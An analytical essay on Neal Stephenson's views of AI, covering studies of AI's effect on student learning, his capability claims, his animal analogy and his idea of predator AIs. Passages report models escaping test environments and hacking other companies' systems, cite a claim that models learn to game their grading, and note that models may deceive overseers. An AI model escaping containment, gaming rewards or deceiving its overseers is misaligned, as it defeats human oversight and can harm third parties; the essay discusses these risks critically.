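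Stephenson told his audience that the group without tools had shown "a lot more cerebral activity", and that this wasn't very surprising but the hard data were still valuable. That is a fair summary, but his claim is about what students lose afterwards, and the data only cover effort during one task. Kosmyna told Scientific American that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad, since it can also be a sign of inefficient thinking or overload, and that the study can't show whether habitual use changes how people think. According to the project page for *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, the conclusions are preliminary and may not hold for tasks other than essay writing.

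Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) are harsher in their *Comment on* the paper. They calculate that the design needed about 159 participants, and note that some comparisons rest on two to four essays per group. They also found that the paper reports one result from the fourth session in opposite directions in different places. The search group could quote their essays as well as the people without tools could, which counts against the idea that relying on any outside tool creates a "cognitive debt". Someone who can't quote a sentence that ChatGPT wrote may have forgotten it or never taken it in, and either way that tells us little about whether she understood the subject. Stanković and colleagues see no strong evidence that LLM use harms performance itself. The original study is consistent with Stephenson's worry, but it is weak evidence for it.

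### Trials that take the AI away

Letting students use AI and then testing them without it is more informative. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture or gene editing, and write an essay of about 500 words. They randomly chose which students could use AI. On an unaided test immediately afterwards, the students with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and graders rated their new, unaided essays more highly. The claim that students who have ChatGPT "learn nothing" is therefore wrong as a generalization.

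How the students used the AI seems to matter. Contractor and Reyes used the conversation logs to class 61% of the AI users as working with the program, mainly by asking it to explain things. Another 9% had it do the work for them, and most of the rest did both. The students who handed over the work submitted better essays in the first session, but had no advantage when they wrote alone a week later. That is roughly what Stephenson would predict, although this group can't have been much bigger than seven people, and they chose how to use the tool.

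Other trials have found harm. In one that Bastani and colleagues published in 2025, with about 1,000 students, unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised scores on mathematics practice by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without it by 17%, as Rismanchian and colleagues report. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) is more relevant to Stephenson's point about grit. In one experiment, people did five reading-comprehension problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, then three more without it, while a control group did all eight alone. Participants could skip any problem. In earlier experiments with fractions, people who had just had AI help did worse on their own and were less persistent, and the reading experiment had similar results. A single session may not show what happens over a childhood, and people who had just lost a helper may simply have been annoyed,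 but this is the effect that Stephenson described, and it appeared quickly.

Whether AI helps or harms learning probably depends on who does the work that the student is supposed to learn from. Contractor and Reyes' students had to absorb facts about a new subject, and those with AI spent more of their time reading and searching and less of it writing. In mathematics practice, students learn by solving the problem, so a student who gets the answer from GPT-4 misses the lesson. Time also matters, because the two groups of undergraduates spent equally long on learning, whereas a student at home can take the answer and stop.

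Many students seem to let chatbots do their schoolwork. Rismanchian and colleagues studied a decade of records from ALEKS, a mathematics platform from the publisher McGraw Hill, where most of the researchers work. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which students have to manipulate on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 26.9% among college students and 31.3% among high-school students, with no detectable change among fifth-graders. In a related placement test, response times showed a similar gap only when students were unsupervised.

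The same placement test gives some idea of how much students lose. On supervised questions about material that students should have retained, the odds of a right answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60% of students used to get a question right, about 53% would now. The estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 2% to 44%, and this wasn't an experiment. But in unsupervised tests the same odds rose by 85%, which is hard to explain without AI.

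These results support Stephenson's exam proposal as a way to find out what students know. They give less support to it as a way to improve learning, because the students who took the supervised test had already learned less. Exams would help only if they led students to study differently in the months beforehand, and none of these studies tested that.

Results are better when somebody sets up the AI to teach. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a team from Google and the education company Eedi ran a trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Pupils who had help from Google's LearnLM model solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, against 60.7% for those who had only human tutors. Expert tutors could revise every message before the pupil saw it, so this system had the check on truth that Stephenson finds missing. In *StudentBench* (2026),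 AI tutors planned lessons, set practice problems and taught by text for the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. Their students gained as much as those with human tutors, despite any mistakes the AI made. The researchers excluded sessions with low effort, very rapid responses or frequent switching between browser tabs. That makes sense for measuring how well a tutor teaches, but it leaves out the students Stephenson is most worried about.

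His Washington Post podcast in December 2025 returned to children and schools and also covered entry-level jobs, where people also learn by doing things badly at first. Contractor and Reyes mention two relevant studies from 2026. Shen and Tamkin found that software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a later test without AI. Autor and colleagues found that an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones, much as Emerson's advice was most useful to readers who were already educated.

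## How capable and how dangerous he thinks AI is

Stephenson has usually thought chatbots weren't very good. In February 2024, Wong asked him whether people were being naive about generative AI. Stephenson thought they were, because of an understandable misconception about what the programs do. "A chatbot is not an oracle", he said, calling it a statistics engine instead.

A chatbot could give good answers even if it were only a statistics engine, because a program that keeps correctly predicting the next line of a proof has to get the mathematics right somehow. The phrase "statistics engine" gives people a good reason to check a chatbot's answers, but they can't infer from it how often those answers will be wrong or what the next model will be able to do.

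In the same reply, Stephenson said it was as if someone had just invented the transistor, and people were starting to buy a couple of products, like the transistor radio, but didn't yet know how transistors would transform society. The comparison suggests he didn't think AI was all hype, since transistors ended up in nearly everything. Bell Labs demonstrated a transistor in 1947, but the first transistor radios didn't go on sale until 1954, and Intel's first microprocessor didn't come out until 1971. AI has moved much faster, at least in what the models can do.

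### Arithmetic, space and extra IQ

In October 2024, Tyler Cowen asked Stephenson on Conversations with Tyler what the biggest flaw in current LLMs was. Stephenson answered that they didn't seem to understand spatial relations or the basic logical relationships between things in the real world. He said they also confidently got arithmetic wrong. He thought a model should reply that the question looks like a math problem, that it is bad at math, and that the user should get out a calculator.

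The part about arithmetic was already a little out of date. LLMs are bad at long multiplication because they write the answer from left to right, while the carrying runs from right to left. But since the summer of 2023, ChatGPT's paying customers had been able to have it write and run a short program to do the calculation. A month before the interview, OpenAI had also released o1-preview, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

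Two years later, the complaint is obsolete. When the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest level of its FrontierMath benchmark of hard mathematics, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and solved the one remaining problem that no earlier AI had solved.

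Stephenson's remark about space has held up better. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text. This supports Stephenson only indirectly, because seeing what is in a picture isn't quite the same as understanding how things fit together in space. The best models also now make few such mistakes.

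The exam is also somewhat relevant to whether models can recognize their own limits. When Kelly and colleagues required correct answers on every repeated try and close variant of a question, the top five models averaged 86%. One right answer therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will handle the next version of the question. But an unreliable model could still warn users that it may be wrong, and Stephenson was asking for that kind of warning. Confident errors were still a topic on his Washington Post podcast in December 2025.

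Cowen suggested that robots could supply the missing sense of space by bumping into trees and feeding the results to an LLM. Stephenson agreed that an AI could learn this way, and said developers already train self-driving cars by building an imaginary city in a game engine and generating video of what a car's camera would see while driving around it. This is far cheaper than sending out a real car. But he called the result "a different brain from a large language model". His distinction is partly about words, since the leading chatbots now take in images as well as text and are still called language models, so it doesn't help much in predicting what a company's next product will be unable to do.

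Cowen then asked whether Stephenson could imagine AGI arriving without people much noticing or caring, with some having big doses of extra IQ in their pockets but the world not changing that much. "Sure," Stephenson said, and told Cowen that he should write the novel. Stephenson only allowed that Cowen's scenario was possible. The idea that people wouldn't much notice or care now looks wrong. In *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Finn (2026) describes an urgent public debate, set off by revelations that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had escaped their secure testing environments and hacked into other companies' systems. It's harder to judge whether the world will change much, since people can argue about a technology for years before it alters how they live.

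Stephenson was more definite about IQ, saying that many people with high IQs fell for ridiculous ideas in the 20th century and that having more IQ in your pocket "doesn't necessarily get you anywhere" with practical decisions. He had been reading about Westerners who went to the Soviet Union and ignored what was happening there. He didn't think kindness was a safe substitute, because many people in terrible political movements had probably believed they were being kind. Self-deception, he said, can make kind people very dangerous.

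This seems right about political judgment but wrong about a lot of other things. The physicists in his *Bomb Light* novels worked out how the nucleus behaves from fairly simple experiments and a lot of deductive reasoning, and within about fifteen years governments had the bomb. Intelligence was what that problem needed, but it didn't make anybody wiser about what to do with the result. If Stephenson is right that people can have a high IQ without good judgment, then abundant IQ looks more dangerous, not less important.

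### Bomb tests in the Pacific

Stephenson also began his May 2025 talk in New Zealand with the bomb. He saw parallels between chatbots and the hydrogen bomb tests of the 1950s, but his point was about how the public sees a new technology, not that chatbots might blow up the world. Hiroshima took the average person by surprise, although scientists had been studying nuclear processes for decades and had already found uses for them. The arms race that followed made explosions look like the only use for nuclear science. Yet ordinary people might have reflected that X-rays, cancer treatments and glow-in-the-dark watch dials were a lot more useful and less threatening. In the same way, a graphic artist whose career is about to vanish "under an AI mushroom cloud" may not know about AI's less obvious and more beneficial uses.

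The point about attention is fair, but the watch dials are a poor example. The women who painted them with radium in the 1910s and 1920s shaped their brushes with their lips, and many fell ill or died. Mundane uses of a technology can also hurt people, and the harm may take longer to notice.

Stephenson uses these tests to show the public overlooking what a technology is good for, while the physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Which Future?* (2026), uses them as a case of leading experts being badly wrong about how dangerous their own device was. Nielsen recounts that Castle Bravo, the bomb the United States set off at Bikini Atoll in 1954, was supposed to yield 6 megatons but yielded 15. Its designers had assumed that lithium-7, which made up more than half the lithium in the fuel, would hardly react. The unexpected fallout caused many deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious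 radiation. Nielsen's lesson seems more relevant to AI, because developers often find out what a model can do only after they have trained it.

### Lapdogs, ravens and hornets

Stephenson then suggested that people already know what it is like to live with intelligences that aren't human, because they live among animals. Stephenson sorts the animals along three axes:

- **How much people matter to the animal.** A dragonfly probably sees a person much as a person sees a cloud. Ravens recognise individual people, sheep depend on them for food and protection, and a lapdog wouldn't last ten minutes in the wild.
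- **How well it understands human minds.** Wolves and dogs have almost identical DNA, but to a wolf a person is just something edible and possibly dangerous, while a trained dog can be "almost painfully tuned in" to what its owner feels and wants.
- **How much harm it can do.** Bears kill on purpose. A horse can crush someone against a wall by accident, and swarming insects can kill through many small injuries.

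Stephenson compared ChatGPT and similar models to lapdogs, because they are acutely tuned in to people and exist to make life easier for them. One model, almost certainly GPT-4o, had just been criticized for flattering its users. He found these the least interesting AIs and thought that sheepdogs, which do useful things people can't do themselves, would matter more in the long run. He also expected AIs like ravens, which are aware of people but don't much care about them, and dragonflies, which don't know that people exist. He said people worry about ending up with AIs like horses, bears or hornets.

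This sorting has quickly become difficult, as GPT-6 Astra shows. On the first axis it belongs near the lapdog, since it needs people to supply electricity and chips, and OpenAI trained it to be useful to them. But this axis mixes up depending on people, noticing them and caring about them. A bear also takes an interest in people, as food, and a model's polite behaviour isn't enough to show which of these applies. On the second axis Astra is close to the trained dog, because it learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Its place on the third depends on what people connect it to. A model that can only write text to one user can do limited harm, but the same model with a computer, a network connection and thousands of copies of itself could do far more. The break-outs that Finn mentions suggest that the leading models aren't harmless. Stephenson found lapdogs the least interesting and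 was waiting for sheepdogs, and Astra is now a sheepdog too, since it solves mathematics that hardly anybody else can.

The axes also interact differently for AI than for dogs. Understanding its owner well usually makes a dog safer, because people have bred dogs for good behaviour for thousands of years, but a program that understands what its overseers want to see may be better at deceiving them.

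TidBITS's *From Animals to AI* summarised the three axes approvingly as food for thought, but one reader there warned against getting too caught up in comparisons with animals. He wrote that AI improves through faster chips and parallel processing, while living things improve through evolution. That contrast is a little too sharp, because training also keeps what works and discards what doesn't, rather like breeding. But he is right that the speeds are very different, and people had much longer to get used to wolves than they have had with AI.

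### AIs that hunt other AIs

Stephenson hopes that competition will keep dangerous AIs in check, as it keeps any single species in nature from taking over completely. He pointed out that a Triceratops could still gore a *T. rex*. He said that if he had the time and knew more about how AIs work, he would build AIs whose sole purpose was to prey on existing models by feeding them bogus data, interrupting their power supplies and discouraging their investors. He saw the alternative as raising a potential superpredator in a sealed petri dish with its every need met. He admitted that probably nobody in the room could carry out his proposal, and he had come to provoke discussion, so it would be unfair to treat it as a worked-out plan.

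There is a serious argument for making AIs compete: if one AI, or one company with an AI, becomes much more powerful than everyone else, nobody is left to correct its mistakes. The science-fiction writer David Brin thinks that attempts to program ethics into AIs can't work. In *Ah, the Unabomber*, he proposes keeping AIs "skeptically competitive with each other" instead, much as modern societies learned to restrain hereditary rulers. People may be unable to check the work of a system cleverer than they are, but a rival system could if it gained something by exposing faults. Stephenson's low opinion of both IQ and kindness as safeguards supports the same approach.

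Nuclear history offers some support. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby says that somewhat more powerful Chinese AI might even be stabilising, because atomic bombs have been dropped on people only while the United States had a monopoly on them. Stephenson had told Cowen that the Soviets would have built a bomb without much delay even without help from spies, because their incentive was so great. When he spoke with Michael Shermer that same month, Skeptic listed mutual assured destruction, "and why it has worked (so far)", among their topics, along with ChatGPT. But deterrence works on leaders who have cities to lose, and it isn't obvious what a program that can be copied would have to lose.

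The larger problem is that a balance among AIs needn't include people. European empires held each other in check for long periods, but this did little to protect the people they colonised. Nature isn't reassuring either, since most species that ever lived are extinct, including *T. rex* and Triceratops, and competition did not stop humans from becoming dominant. Stephenson says that thinking of animals as less intelligent is "usually not wrong". People have kept their place among bears and horses largely by being more intelligent, and the worry about AI is that people will lose this advantage.

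He partly answers this by saying that people must "become fit competitors ourselves", which leads him to students, exams and what he called his main current worry. Better schools are worth having anyway, but no school can keep up with the pace of AI systems, which went from solving almost none of FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems to solving nearly all of them in fourteen months.

The predators could also make things worse. Anyone who trained an AI to poison data, cut off power and frighten investors would be teaching it many of the skills that make an AI dangerous. The models that survived its attacks would tend to be the hardest to interrupt, but their developers need to be able to switch them off. One commenter on Stephenson's post had a more sensible version, which keeps the competition but gives it an owner, a limited target and a reason to stop. He suggested that governments pay companies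 to attack government systems continuously with AI tools, to find the weak points and perhaps evolve a "network guard dog".

### Eyelash mites

In the discussion after the talk, Stephenson brought up the mites that live at the base of people's eyelashes, eating dead skin cells and generally doing no harm. The mites and most of their hosts don't know about each other, but the mites' food keeps turning up. He suggested that if AIs are everything their most fervent believers say they are, people might end up living like the mites, "not just subsisting, but thriving" on tiny quantities of whatever vastly smarter machines throw away.

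*Could advanced AI turn us into eyelash mites?* (Toohey, 2025), a Boing Boing article, focuses on the idea that humanity's future might be irrelevance instead of extinction. This makes the idea sound like a forecast, but Stephenson raised it as a conditional digression. The mite comparison also fits oddly with the rest of his talk, because he had just warned that people could become like Wells's Eloi, dependent on technologies they don't understand, and mites are about as dependent as a creature can be.

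The arrangement is also less secure than it sounds. Mites live on what their host doesn't need, but people need land, energy and a breathable atmosphere, which a fast-growing machine economy might well use. Mites and their hosts also had millions of years to adapt to each other through natural selection. And when mites do cause trouble, people treat the infestation without hesitation.

### Takeover and control

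Others expect something much worse, and soon. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading.

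Stephenson and Christiano agree that a machine can be dangerous without hating anyone. They differ on how urgent the danger is, though they spoke eighteen months apart, during rapid progress, and more importantly on where it comes from. Stephenson treats AIs like animals whose natures are more or less fixed, and asks how to live among them. Christiano describes how training gives them those natures. If he is right, adding more AIs would not help much, because the predator AIs would also be trained for high scores and could learn to game them too. A forest is stable partly because its species have very different histories, but the leading models learn from much the same data by much the same methods. They may well share their faults, and they might find it easier to cooperate with each other than to fight.

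Competition doesn't maintain itself either. Reason's October podcast interview with Stephenson, *The untold story behind the race for the atomic bomb* (2026), covers the internet's early promise of decentralisation and how Big Tech came to dominate it. He had already told Cowen that authoritarian governments took a couple of decades to learn how to use the internet, and by then had surveillance tools that the West had "naively provided".

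His conversations in 2026 have dealt more with people and institutions than with new kinds of animal, though his hosts helped choose the topics. Old School with Shilo Brooks' *Neal Stephenson on AI, Rome, and How Civilizations Decline* (2026) was about Edward Gibbon's history of the Roman Empire, and whether barbarians, Christianity, decadence or a failing elite had brought the empire down. On 13 October, the day his second *Bomb Light* novel came out, he spoke with Zander Rose for Wide Margins, a series by WordPress.com. Rose (2026) writes in *When Technology Outruns Its Institutions* that the conversation's common theme was how people control technology and who gets to shape it as it advances. Stephenson offered little on that question in his New Zealand talk. His one practical proposal there for policymakers was the handwritten exam, which would not restrain a company training a dangerous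 model.
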